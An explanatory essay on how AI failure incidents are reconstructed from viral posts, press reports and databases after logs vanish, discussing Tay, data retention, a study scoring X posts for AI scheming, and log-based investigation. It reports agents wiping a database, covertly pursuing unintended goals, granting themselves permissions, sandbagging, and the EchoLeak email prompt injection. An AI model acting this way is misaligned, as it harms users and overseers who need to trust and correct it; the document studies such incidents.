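# Reconstructing AI failure incidents from viral posts after the original logs are gone

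## How an AI failure becomes a public record, and what is lost

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm. For example, a chatbot may give a patient dangerous advice, a programming tool may wipe a company's files, or a bot may post abuse under its maker's name. Journalists, researchers, regulators and the editors of incident databases study these events, but seldom from the system's own records, because the records are often gone by the time anyone asks or the company that holds them keeps them private. Outsiders have to rely on a screenshot that a user posted, press articles about the post, and perhaps a database entry that summarises the articles.

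How much such evidence can support depends on what information was lost. A log is the record a system makes of its own activity, including inputs, outputs, calls to software tools, times and identifiers. A transcript is only the text of an exchange between a user and an AI system, and it may be complete or partial. Viral chatbot conversations are transcripts, usually partial ones.

### From log to database entry

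Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, keeps logs that record far more than the conversation. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.) According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the program writes a file for each session, called a transcript, to the user's own disk. The transcript includes whatever passes through a tool, including the contents of documents, the output of commands and pasted text. It can also contain the tool definitions, the request parameters and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's first message and which users normally never see. An investigator who has this file can check which command ran and what it returned.

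A screenshot records only what was visible on the screen. It omits the system prompt and any earlier turns that had scrolled out of view, and the interface may have hidden the tool calls or collapsed them into a single line. The model is identified by product name at most, and one product name can cover several model versions. The phone's clock may be visible, but the time of each message usually is not. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026), in *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, make the general point that an image of an interface captures its visible surface but loses the timing, interaction and context that a viewer would need to understand it.

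The user then picks one exchange from a longer conversation, crops the image, and posts it with a caption that steers the reader. Other people copy the picture to other platforms. Zaki and colleagues reproduce a Facebook post containing a screenshot of an Instagram post, which in turn contained a screenshot of a tweet. They also describe people stitching several posts into one image to build a storyline, which can put posts made hours or weeks apart side by side. Provenance, the traceable history of a piece of evidence from its capture to the copy in hand, tends to break at this stage because a picture has no working link to what it shows.

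A press article about the post is a retelling, written from another account rather than from the log, and small details can change. In March 2016 two outlets quoted the same deleted tweet by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Fortune (2016) capitalized the names Bush and Donald Trump, while Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) put them in lower case, so at most one of the two reproduces the tweet exactly. Retelling can also change how the incident is described. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* points out that headlines kept calling Tay a neo-Nazi or an anti-Semite, which suggests a more coherent ideology than the bot showed. But reporters also add material that no screenshot contains. They obtained a statement from Microsoft conceding that some of Tay's replies were "inappropriate", which confirmed that the bot had misbehaved.

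The last stage is an entry in a collection such as the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of these events. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain how its editors write one. The description runs to about 500 characters and usually omits long lists of examples and most later developments. Editors may leave the exact model unknown, provided that a source establishes that AI was involved. They date the incident to the day of the harmful event if they can find it. Otherwise, they work down a list of substitutes that includes the date of a lawsuit and ends with the publication date of the article they started from. A researcher who compares AIID dates with model release dates may therefore, for some entries, be using the date of a news story.

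Pictures can also disappear. In the AIID's text of the Business Insider article, the photo credit "Twitter" marks where the screenshots of Tay's tweets used to be. The reporter remarks that a user appears to have dictated the tweet shown "here", but a reader of the database text cannot see which tweet that was.

The guide's governing principle is that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every claim. Atherton and McGregor rank the sources an editor may use to start a new entry, with court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures at the top. A first-hand social media post ranks fourth and is acceptable when it is the only direct evidence and somebody can preserve or corroborate it. They advise editors to avoid screenshots and reposts whose origin nobody can trace.

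They also distinguish incidents from reports. A report is one source, such as a post or an article, that describes an incident, and one incident may have many reports. When a second outlet covers the same event, or a lawsuit follows a year later, the editor attaches the new document to the existing entry. Tay is Incident 6 in the AIID, with 28 reports attached, including the Business Insider article and Microsoft's apology. Counting reports as incidents would count this one 2016 episode 28 times.

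### How the originals disappear

In the simplest case, the user deletes the chat. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (November 2026 version) states that saved chats stay in an account until the user deletes them or, in an organisation's account, until the organisation's retention policy removes them. A deleted chat disappears from view immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. Legal duties can delay deletion. OpenAI told its users that a court order suspended such deletions until 26 September 2025. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for Claude's consumer plans, with a longer list of exceptions.

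In other cases, logs are deleted automatically after a set period. This is normal when a company builds its product on another firm's model through an API, a connection for software. Anthropic's terms for API customers, in a version of November 2025, provide for automatic deletion of inputs and outputs within 30 days. Some customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* narrowed that option on 9 June 2026. For its Mythos-class models, then its most capable, the company now keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, whatever the customer had agreed before. It says its staff and classifiers can detect some attacks only by looking across many requests. Customers on the Enterprise plan can set their own retention period for saved chats, with a minimum of 30 days, and Anthropic warns them that nobody can recover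 the data afterwards.

| Record | How long it ordinarily lasts | Main exceptions | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons; de-identified copies | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days | A user who saves it turns it into a regular chat | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Claude chat (consumer plan) that the user deletes | Up to 30 days | 2 years if automated systems flag it; 5 years if the user sent it as feedback; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allowed training | Anthropic, undated |
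| Inputs and outputs through Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Nothing kept under zero data retention; longer to enforce the usage policy or comply with the law | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| The same, for Mythos-class models | 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it | Anthropic, in force since 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Code session file on the user's computer | 30 days by default | The user can set any period from 1 day upwards | Anthropic, November 2026 |

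When a conversation trips an automated safety check, the provider can keep it nearly two years longer than an ordinary one, so it may well still have the exchanges that matter most as incidents. Outsiders cannot see those records, though. If no classifier flags a failure, such as plausible but wrong medical advice, the provider keeps the conversation for only the usual 30 days after the user deletes it. De-identified copies kept for training are of little use here, because an investigator needs to connect a record to a particular user and screenshot.

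Coding tools add another way to lose evidence, because the fullest record may be on the user's own machine. In October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that he had 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs and that the program would delete them after 30 days. Willison (2025) called this a "nasty default" and published a setting that delays the deletion for 274 years. dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing*, relaying a story in The Register, describes complaints from people whose session files had vanished without warning. Anthropic replied, in effect, that they should have read the documentation. The company may still have a copy, but Anthropic's *Data usage* gives 30 days for that copy as well, or five years for consumers who let the company train on their data. A programmer who discovers in June that an agent damaged a project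 in April may have only what he photographed or pasted into a message at the time.

In the cases so far, either the user or a timer removed the record. A developer or a platform can also take down what a bot said in public, as Microsoft did with Tay.

### Why people take screenshots of posts that may vanish

Some people screenshot posts because they know the originals may disappear. Zaki and colleagues at Old Dominion University identify six motives for sharing screenshots of social media posts: moving content between platforms that block each other's previews, keeping evidence of posts that the author may delete, combining several posts, joking, annotating, and discussing a post without giving its author the clicks. Their examples of keeping evidence include a tweet in which the British royal family's account misspelled the surname of Princess Eugenie's fiancé, which it then deleted, and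 one in which the actor Charlie Sheen shared his own telephone number. In both cases, screenshots were circulating too soon for deletion to help. Zaki and colleagues describe such a screenshot as a hedge against future deletion that moves custody of the post from its author to one or more of its readers.

Their study builds a classification from examples and gives no figure for how often each motive occurs. An earlier survey by Cramer and colleagues, which they summarise, lists keeping evidence among the main reasons people give for taking screenshots, along with saving recipes and sharing funny posts, but the share of screenshots taken as evidence is unknown. Their study also covers screenshots of posts that never existed, made as satire or to deceive.

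All of this research concerns public posts. Thousands of people may have seen a tweet before its author removed it, but normally only the user has seen a conversation with a chatbot. A screenshot is then the only public trace of the event, unless the user also publishes a share link, a web address created by the chatbot service that shows the saved conversation to anyone who has the link.

### Tay

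Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016. The bot talked like a teenager and was supposed to get smarter from its conversations. Users soon had it praising Hitler and calling for genocide, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. The technology is long out of date, but Tay is still useful as a case study in evidence because the record is incomplete even though its outputs were public from the first minute and dozens of journalists were watching. Microsoft then published a blog post, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), which apologised for the tweets and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

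While reporters were still writing about Tay, Microsoft was deleting some of its worst tweets, but Business Insider found that many extremely inflammatory ones were still up. Its reporter could say only that one tweet insulting the games developer Zoe Quinn, which she had saved as a screengrab, "seems to have been deleted". A day later, Snopes (2016) noted that many of the more offensive tweets were gone, though it could still embed Tay's harmless sign-off about needing sleep. The surviving record is skewed because the account kept the milder tweets while press screenshots preserved the most shocking ones, and neither set gives a fair idea of a typical Tay tweet.

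On 30 March Tay came back online by accident during testing and got stuck in a loop, telling itself and others several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. It had an audience of more than 200,000 followers, according to a second article in Fortune (2016). The account then went private, so only existing followers could still see the milder sample that was left of the original record.

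Evidence of who wrote the words is harder to recover. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to, a feature widely known as "repeat after me", so some of the notorious tweets were a user's words and others were not. Business Insider quotes Tay answering a question with the claim that the comedian Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism", which a user is unlikely to have dictated. To tell the two kinds apart, a reader needs the message that came just before. A screenshot cropped to Tay's tweet does not include it, and once Microsoft had deleted the tweet, nobody could click through to the exchange around it. Even with the page in front of him, Business Insider's reporter wrote only that dictation "appears to be" what had happened in one instance. When a tweet survives only as text in an article, without the surrounding exchange, nobody outside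 Microsoft can tell whether a user dictated it.

Microsoft's staff may also have begun to edit Tay's output. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected this after the bot sent several nearly identical replies declaring that "Gamer Gate sux" and that all genders are equal. Her theory appears in one of the 28 reports on Tay in the AI Incident Database, an encyclopaedia-style article pieced together from press coverage, with the footnote numbers still in the text. The database lists both this article and Microsoft's own statement as "reports".

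Knowing who wrote the offensive tweets would help explain what went wrong. Microsoft mainly blamed hostile users. Russell Thomas, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), blamed poor software testing that had left an obvious exploit in place, and rejected the popular account that trolls taught an AI to be racist. Harvard's *Tay* identifies two weaknesses, the repeat feature and poor filtering of what the bot learned from. If users dictated most of the offensive tweets through the repeat feature, Thomas is largely right and the bot had learned very little. The filtering matters more if Tay composed most of them itself. A count from the log would do much to settle the question, but no such count is public.

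The published totals do not show how many of Tay's own tweets were offensive, which anyone assessing the failure would want to know first. The encyclopaedia-style report gives more than 96,000 tweets before the first shutdown, a count that cannot include the burst of 30 March. Best Practice AI, a secondary source, quotes "nearly 100,000", which could easily be the same figure rounded differently. *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft’s racist chatbot disaster*, from the social media monitoring firm Visibrain, reports 133,160, but that is a count of other people's tweets about the affair.

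### Two views of such evidence

Some people who work with this material think that public posts and press reports, if gathered early and labelled honestly, are enough to establish that a failure happened and to warn others, and that waiting for logs would leave almost nothing recorded. Others think that only logs and a proper investigation can show what a system did, and that a collection of viral posts mostly reflects what people chose to share. They disagree on four questions: whether a transcript is genuine, which model version produced it, what the system did and why, and how many incidents there were. All four are open when the evidence is a screenshot of a private chat. The first two hardly arose with Tay, because its tweets came from one known account in full public view.

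## The case for using public posts and press reports as evidence

Supporters of using public posts and press reports as evidence accept that they are weaker than logs, but two groups have built working methods on them. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collect millions of posts and treat them as signals, roughly as a drug regulator treats reports of side effects. The editors of the AI Incident Database record what sources allege about each event, without judging whether it is true.

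### Posts as signals

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that an AI system's user or developer did not intend. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from laboratory tests, which have known weaknesses. A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, or the experimenters may build a scenario so artificial that it encourages the behaviour they are looking for. Tests that rely on heavy prompting can also show that a model is able to scheme, but they give little evidence of whether it tends to. Users' posts, by contrast, describe systems in everyday use.

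The method is a form of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means collecting and analyzing publicly available material to establish facts. It requires no secret information, no legal powers and no help from AI companies, which might refuse for legal or commercial reasons. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the social media platform X because many programmers and AI specialists use it, and because users had already broken news of failures there, such as when a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a customer's database in 2025.

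To enter the collection, a post had to mention AI, contain either a word suggesting misbehaviour or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a share link. The researchers used more than 1,000 keywords, including research jargon such as "sandbag" (to underperform on a test deliberately) and common words such as "lie", "delete", "problem" and "feedback". The alarm terms included "yikes", "skynet" and a skull emoji. Such broad terms bring in much irrelevant material, and the search returned about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Requiring an image or a link also excluded posts that described a failure only in words.

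A fast, cheap language model then sorted the posts into four levels of relevance, from none to high. The researchers told it to rate a post higher when in doubt, because they wanted to lose as few real cases as possible and accepted many false alarms as a result. Their description of the results suggests that only posts rated high went forward, which left 183,420, or about 5% of the total.

A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read each of these posts together with its images. It extracted the text of any visible conversation and scored the post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or "scheming-related" behaviour. The wider term includes misalignment or concealment on its own, so an agent that openly disobeys an instruction can qualify.

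| Score | What the post contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant: jokes, adverts, hypothetical discussion |
| 1 | An ordinary error, a misunderstanding, or misbehaviour that the user provoked |
| 2 | A relevant claim with no evidence |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation is at least as plausible |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour with evidence, but the context is unclear or other explanations remain plausible |
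| 5 | Clear evidence, and an ordinary explanation is less plausible; the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility open to some doubt |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | Unambiguous, verifiable evidence of serious behaviour that is both strategic and covert |

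The cut-off score is 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers counted 698 incidents that scored 5 or higher, and nearly three-quarters of these (516) scored exactly 5. At that score, the evidence may be partial and the post's credibility may be in some doubt.

The scale also combines two measures, since a post's score rises from 2 to 5 mainly with better evidence and from 6 to 8 largely with worse behaviour. A minor act of disobedience with perfect documentation would score about 6 at most. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore describe the scores as a relative guide to what deserves further investigation, and warn against reading them as an absolute measure of severity or likelihood.

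Other parts of the prompt are stricter. The model must exclude or mark down ordinary errors, refusals that work as the developer intended, complaints about political bias, extended role-play about machine consciousness and several other common false alarms. It must ignore the poster's tone and choose the lower score when torn between two. A post without a transcript should score 0, although the scale gives 2 to a bare claim, and it fails either way. (One case did reach the final set without a transcript, on the strength of an email exchange.)

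In the last step, the researchers read incidents that scored particularly high or illustrated a behaviour of interest, sometimes using a language model to search the collection. In some cases they looked into the background or tried to corroborate the claim. For the rest, the model's reading of the post was the only assessment of the evidence.

### What the validation measured

To check the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked 52 posts, some with examples of each behaviour they had identified and some with none. Two expert reviewers scored every post on the same scale, and the researchers averaged their scores. If the two scores differed by more than two points, the reviewers discussed them until they converged. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each.

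The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by luck. In its simplest form:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people sort posts into credible and not credible, and each calls half of them credible, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

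The study measures agreement on its 0 to 9 scores with quadratic weighted kappa, which gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. It squares the gap between the two scores, so a 5 and a 6 count as 1, while a 1 and an 8 count as 49. It then compares the total with what random pairing of the same scores would produce. The two reviewers reached 0.70, meaning that their squared disagreements came to 30% of the chance level. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus, the best result of the nine models, and was also the most consistent from one run to the next. A common rule of thumb calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement.

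Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the model agreed with the two reviewers' average score more closely (0.77) than the reviewers agreed with each other. This comparison favors the model, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than either person's and so easier to agree with. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer separately. The researchers also used these 52 posts to choose the best of nine models, so part of its lead may be luck, and they give no margin of error.

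Because kappa squares the gaps between scores, a 4 against a 5 barely lowers it, yet that difference decides whether a post counts as an incident, and most of the incidents scored 5. The test set was also unlike the stream of posts the model had to judge. Only 895 of those 183,420 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, roughly half of the 895 would be false. That error rate is hypothetical, but a test on 52 posts could not rule it out. The researchers also report no comparable test of the cheaper model, so the number of genuine cases among the 3.2 million posts it discarded is unknown.

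Even perfect agreement between the reviewers and the model would not show that the posts were true, because they all judged the same words and pictures. Suppose a user forges a convincing screenshot in which a coding agent deletes a database and then lies about it. If both reviewers and the model give it a 7, kappa goes up. The prompt itself bases high scores on what a sceptical safety researcher would think "seeing only this post". To measure accuracy, the researchers would need a sample of posts whose truth they knew from another source, such as the original logs, and could then count how often high-scoring posts described real events.

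The same limit applies to a pilot in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The pilot compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on reports from the AI Incident Database to test whether the models classify incidents as consistently as people do. Consistency matters for a tracker that sorts thousands of documents, but it doesn't show whether the documents are accurate.

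### Four ways a post can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge four risks to authenticity. A user may fake the transcript, or show a real one but lie or exaggerate about what led up to it. A user may also share a real transcript and describe it honestly, but the behaviour may be an ordinary error that only looks like scheming. Or the behaviour may have come from an experiment, which would make it useless as evidence about everyday use.

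The researchers' safeguards are almost all instructions to the scoring model. To guard against fakes, it must filter out the kinds of post where fakes are common, such as promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and assess whether the evidence is plausible. To guard against exaggeration, it must give lower scores to posts with unclear context. If the evidence doesn't distinguish scheming from a mistake, the model must classify it as a mistake. It also labels experiments so that the researchers can exclude them, though they admit that this labelling is imperfect.

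These instructions probably work best against misreading, because a transcript often contains the clues that reveal an ordinary error. They are weakest against deliberate forgery. A joke account is easy to filter out, but a serious, technically literate fake has the features that earn a high score. A false account of the context is nearly as hard to catch, since the model must rely on the poster's description of what came before the first visible line. For privacy, the researchers remove usernames and display names before surfacing a post, which removes a clue to who is speaking, although they link to each example post in their main table.

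They concede that some inauthentic reports will have got through, and suggest contacting the person who posted when a use of the data requires more certainty. In future versions they want to give priority to share links, which they say nobody can doctor, and to develop ways to spot manipulated screenshots. They also say researchers should never rely on transcripts alone, but should use them alongside experiments, regulators' reports and the companies' own monitoring data.

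### The comparison with drug side effects

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend using unverified reports by citing the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and health workers report suspected side effects of medicines to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They argue that the cards are valuable taken together, even though nobody can vouch for every one.

The comparison holds for what such reports can and cannot show. A Yellow Card needs only a suspicion. In *Yellow card reporting for healthcare professionals*, AWTTC asks NHS staff in Wales to report without delay even if they doubt that the drug was responsible. Most reactions still go unreported. In *Yellow Card*, an article responding to a decline in reporting in 2018, the MHRA put the share reported at only 10% of serious reactions and between 2% and 4% of others. Attention also distorts the numbers.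 In a reply to a freedom of information request, the MHRA explained that reporting tends to peak in a medicine's first year or two on the market and then falls. It also said that Yellow Card data cannot be used to calculate reaction rates or compare the safety of different drugs.

Posts about AI probably follow a similar pattern, with a burst of screenshots after each new release. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent limit in their method, which cannot determine whether one model is more prone to scheming than another. Within that limit, the analogy supports the modest claim that a collection of unverified reports can turn up a behaviour worth investigating.

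The MHRA's documents are not perfectly consistent on comparing drugs. *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* says it may be possible to compare medicines of the same class once enough information has come in, and gives ibuprofen as an example. Yellow Card data contributed to the evidence that ibuprofen carries the lowest risk of stomach and bowel side effects among similar painkillers, but the regulator had other evidence as well.

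The comparison starts to fail once a report has been submitted. According to the MHRA, a team of doctors, pharmacists and scientists assesses every report submitted through the Yellow Card website and evaluates it alongside clinical trials and the medical literature. If the evidence is too thin to act on, the regulator keeps the issue under close review, according to MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance*. In the study of X, a language model read the post in isolation, and most incidents got no further assessment. The researchers are stricter than the Yellow Card scheme about which reports they accept, since they tell the model to assume a mundane error when in doubt, but they do much less with a report after accepting it.

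The people reporting have different incentives too. A nurse who fills in a Yellow Card sends it to a regulator and gains little from it, whereas a user who posts a shocking screenshot may gain thousands of followers. Guidance from the former Committee on Safety of Medicines, an advisory body, warns that a drug did not necessarily cause the reactions listed against it, because the patient may have taken other medicines or have an underlying disease. That warning is about the cause of a reaction that is assumed to have happened, but a reader of a screenshot must first establish that the event took place.

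Public posts have the advantage of openness. According to MHRA's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme*, the regulator and its predecessors had analysed Yellow Card reports almost entirely in house since the scheme began in 1964. By contrast, Shaffer Shane and colleagues published their full prompt, and anyone can follow their links and disagree with a score while the posts stay up.

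In guidelines that accompany its data, the MHRA also encourages publication but wants authors to make the limits of interpretation clear. The study of posts on X included similar cautions, but some of them were lost in press coverage. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that chatbots "are increasingly going rogue, according to a new study". The researchers had found a rise in posts that met their criteria. They listed wider use of agents, changes in what people report and a change in the systems themselves as possible reasons.

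### Allegations on the record

The editors of the AI Incident Database avoid much of this trouble because their governing principle is to record allegations. A newspaper article or a court filing can therefore support an entry even when no outsider can prove that the event happened. The entry can be accurate even if the allegation is false, as long as it is worded as a report of what was alleged.

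In the October 2026 edition of their guide, Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to answer before they open an entry. The entry must concern a specific event, not a general trend or a criticism of a product. Editors must be able to identify an AI system, or at least its type. The system must also have helped cause the harm, which editors test by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If an AI company leaks its employees' data through badly set access controls, editors leave the leak out of the database because it would probably have happened without the AI system.

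The fourth question is whether there was harm or a credible near miss. This criterion excludes a large share of viral chatbot posts, because a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually just a product error. A near miss requires outside intervention. An event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The last question is whether the evidence is adequate. A single source can be enough if it supports the essential event and the editor can express what remains uncertain "without turning the record into speculation".

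The ranking of sources applies to the source that an editor uses to establish the entry. It puts official documents first, independent reporting with clear sourcing second, specialist or local outlets with facts that nobody else has third, and first-hand social media posts fourth. The best source need not be the earliest. Atherton and McGregor warn against rewrites that add no new reporting, and they do not treat official documents as neutral. A company's disclosure is good evidence of what the company said, but it may be self-protective about who was to blame, so the strongest entries combine it with independent journalism.

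The wording of an entry carries the rest of the method. Editors match the verb to the kind of evidence they hold:

| What the sources contain | How the editor words the title |
|---|---|
| An allegation by a source, or a pending lawsuit | "Reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" |
| An admission of the event, but not of wider wrongdoing | States the admitted event directly, and stays cautious about disputed causes or harm |
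| A formal finding by a court or regulator | States the finding directly, naming the body where useful |
| A settlement without an admission | Continues to call the wrongdoing alleged |
| A dispute over whether AI made the material | Attributes the judgement, as in "Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated" |

If later reporting undermines a central claim in an entry, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the entry or stop adding to it. Editors may reclassify or remove the entry if no evidence of AI involvement remains.

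The scheme separates allegations from admissions and findings, which most headlines don't do. But it makes no further distinctions within the first row of the table. "Reportedly" can introduce a claim from a newspaper investigation with documents and several witnesses, or a claim from one person's post. Readers have to open the attached reports to tell which, as Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to do. Anyone who downloads the database and counts rows will probably overlook the word "reportedly".

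### What the editors learned about uncertainty

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies four recurring difficulties. One is that some events have no clear start or finish. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped produce false accusations of fraud against families, and it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm ended. Another is that some failures recur, as when a chatbot with millions of users misleads thousands of them in nearly the same way. A third is that some harms fall on society as a whole and may be invisible in any one person's experience. The paper cites the claim that YouTube's recommendations pushed videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result.

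The remaining difficulty, uncertainty about the facts, is the most relevant to using public posts. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to an editor from information that is unattainable. The exact configuration of a commercial chatbot is usually unavailable, because the company has it and the editor does not. Information is unattainable when nobody can recover it, for example because the system logged too little or someone destroyed or corrupted the log. Causation can also be unattainable, since it depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which no record contains.

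A law requiring companies to report incidents would therefore still leave gaps. Paeth and colleagues add that aviation and cybersecurity have kept up incident reporting despite similar uncertainty. This is a good reason not to wait for complete evidence before recording an incident. It does not settle how much uncertainty would make a record useless, however, and a database built from press reports starts with far more uncertainty than a company that holds its own logs.

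One remedy is to label the uncertainty of each claim. Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures classification scheme mark each technical cause as known or potential. They also record their reasons and the passage they relied on, so that others can revise the judgement later. This is more exact than writing "reportedly", but it takes expert labour, and annotators had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the collection at the time. Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that the core editing method did not explicitly address this kind of uncertainty. The 2026 guide does, through rules on wording and an optional note where editors can explain a doubt.

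The editors also found that trained annotators still differed. In another scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeatedly refining the definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it. Paeth and colleagues attribute this partly to annotators' cultural and personal experience. The two experts who scored posts for the study of X also disagreed on some posts, with a kappa of 0.70.

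### What each method's supporters object to in the other

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the AI Incident Database extremely valuable for many kinds of harm but object to its dependence on the press. Journalists favour stories that are novel or emotive, have a human victim or involve measurable harm such as a death. A coding agent that quietly gives itself extra permissions has none of these features. They also object that a report can take days, weeks or even months to reach a database. They consider even the European Union's AI Act too slow, because it allows between 2 and 15 days to report serious incidents, while an emergency response might need information within hours or minutes.

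To support the charge of bias, they report that the database held only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X. Some of that gap must come from the difference in scope. Their scale includes behaviour that harmed nobody, and they describe most of the harms they found as limited, minor or easy to reverse. Many of their incidents would therefore fail the database's fourth question even if newspapers had covered them. The advantage in speed is also largely undemonstrated, because the published study looked back over five months of posts.

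Posts on X, like press reports, favour dramatic incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their collection to lean towards behaviour striking enough to post about, among technically minded users whose employers do not forbid it. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Both collections depend on what somebody thought worth publishing, but they miss different incidents.

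Atherton and McGregor's criticism of the study of X is mostly implicit. They do not discuss the study, but their rules would exclude much of its raw material. They tell editors to avoid sources like stray screenshots. They list "automation bias", which means trusting generated summaries or suggestions without checking the source, among common editing faults. They would also normally file a study that reports only an overall pattern as an "issue", their term for a hazard without a qualifying event.

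A database built from press reports can still record such a pattern as if it were an event. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded the study, also funds a Loss of Control Observatory that reports monthly incident counts. In August 2026 the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, added an entry based on an article about the observatory's July total of more than 300 incidents. The entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), has an AI-generated summary, and the explanation of its label is that the article "clearly describes multiple realized harms". A reader would have to work back from the summary to the article, and then to the observatory's count, before reaching any individual post.

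## The case for relying on logs and investigations

People who want logs and formal investigations accept that a screenshot can show that something went wrong, but they hold that only the system's own records can show why. Suppose a shopper asks an online store's AI agent about an order and gets useless general advice. The developer may have written poor instructions for the agent, the store's order system may have been limiting requests so that the agent could not look up the purchase, or the agent may have misread the right record. Each fault needs a different repair, but the shopper's screenshot would look the same in all three cases.

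### Finding a cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) turn this view into a method in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back through cockpit conditions and poor supervision to the airline's practices. Their framework for agents has three kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | What it includes | Example | Records that help to identify it |
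|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its user and tools) | In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor | The task, the tools, and the information available | A limit on requests stops an agent from looking up a customer's order | The user's prompt, outside text that the model read, the state and errors of each tool |
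| Cognitive error | A failure to notice, understand, decide or act properly | A model complies with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, because the user has encoded the text | Reasoning traces (text a model writes while working towards an answer), responses and actions |

They use "cognitive" to describe a visible flaw in what an agent does, without claiming that it thinks as people do. In their example, a programming assistant adding payments to a website may overlook a route that already exists in the code (observation), or treat a subscription as a one-time payment and bill the customer only once (understanding). It may build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling when writing the code (action execution).

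Investigators need records to test the hypotheses that the framework generates. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. They divide an activity log into seven parts: system prompts, user prompts, outside information, scaffolding logs, reasoning traces, responses and actions, and metadata such as times and identifiers. A typical screenshot preserves two of these, the user's prompt and the model's response, and often only part of each. Documentation and access matter because an investigator may need to reproduce the incident, which requires the same model version and settings.

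EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the limits of public information. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data, a technique known as prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces. Without them, it is also hard to judge whether Microsoft's repair fixed the underlying fault.

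Public databases rely mostly on press reports and lack nearly all of this material, and a developer that contributes voluntarily has good reasons to withhold users' prompts and details of its own technology. This limits how precisely anyone can identify a cause. Annotators working from public information attributed offensive remarks by the Korean chatbot Luda to "distributional bias". Fuller records could show, for example, whether the instructions given to human raters had skewed the feedback used in training. Developers can investigate their own products in much more depth. OpenAI's staff, for example, can find the log of a ChatGPT conversation when a complaint includes its ID. But each company has access only to its own incidents, and outsiders cannot check its analysis.

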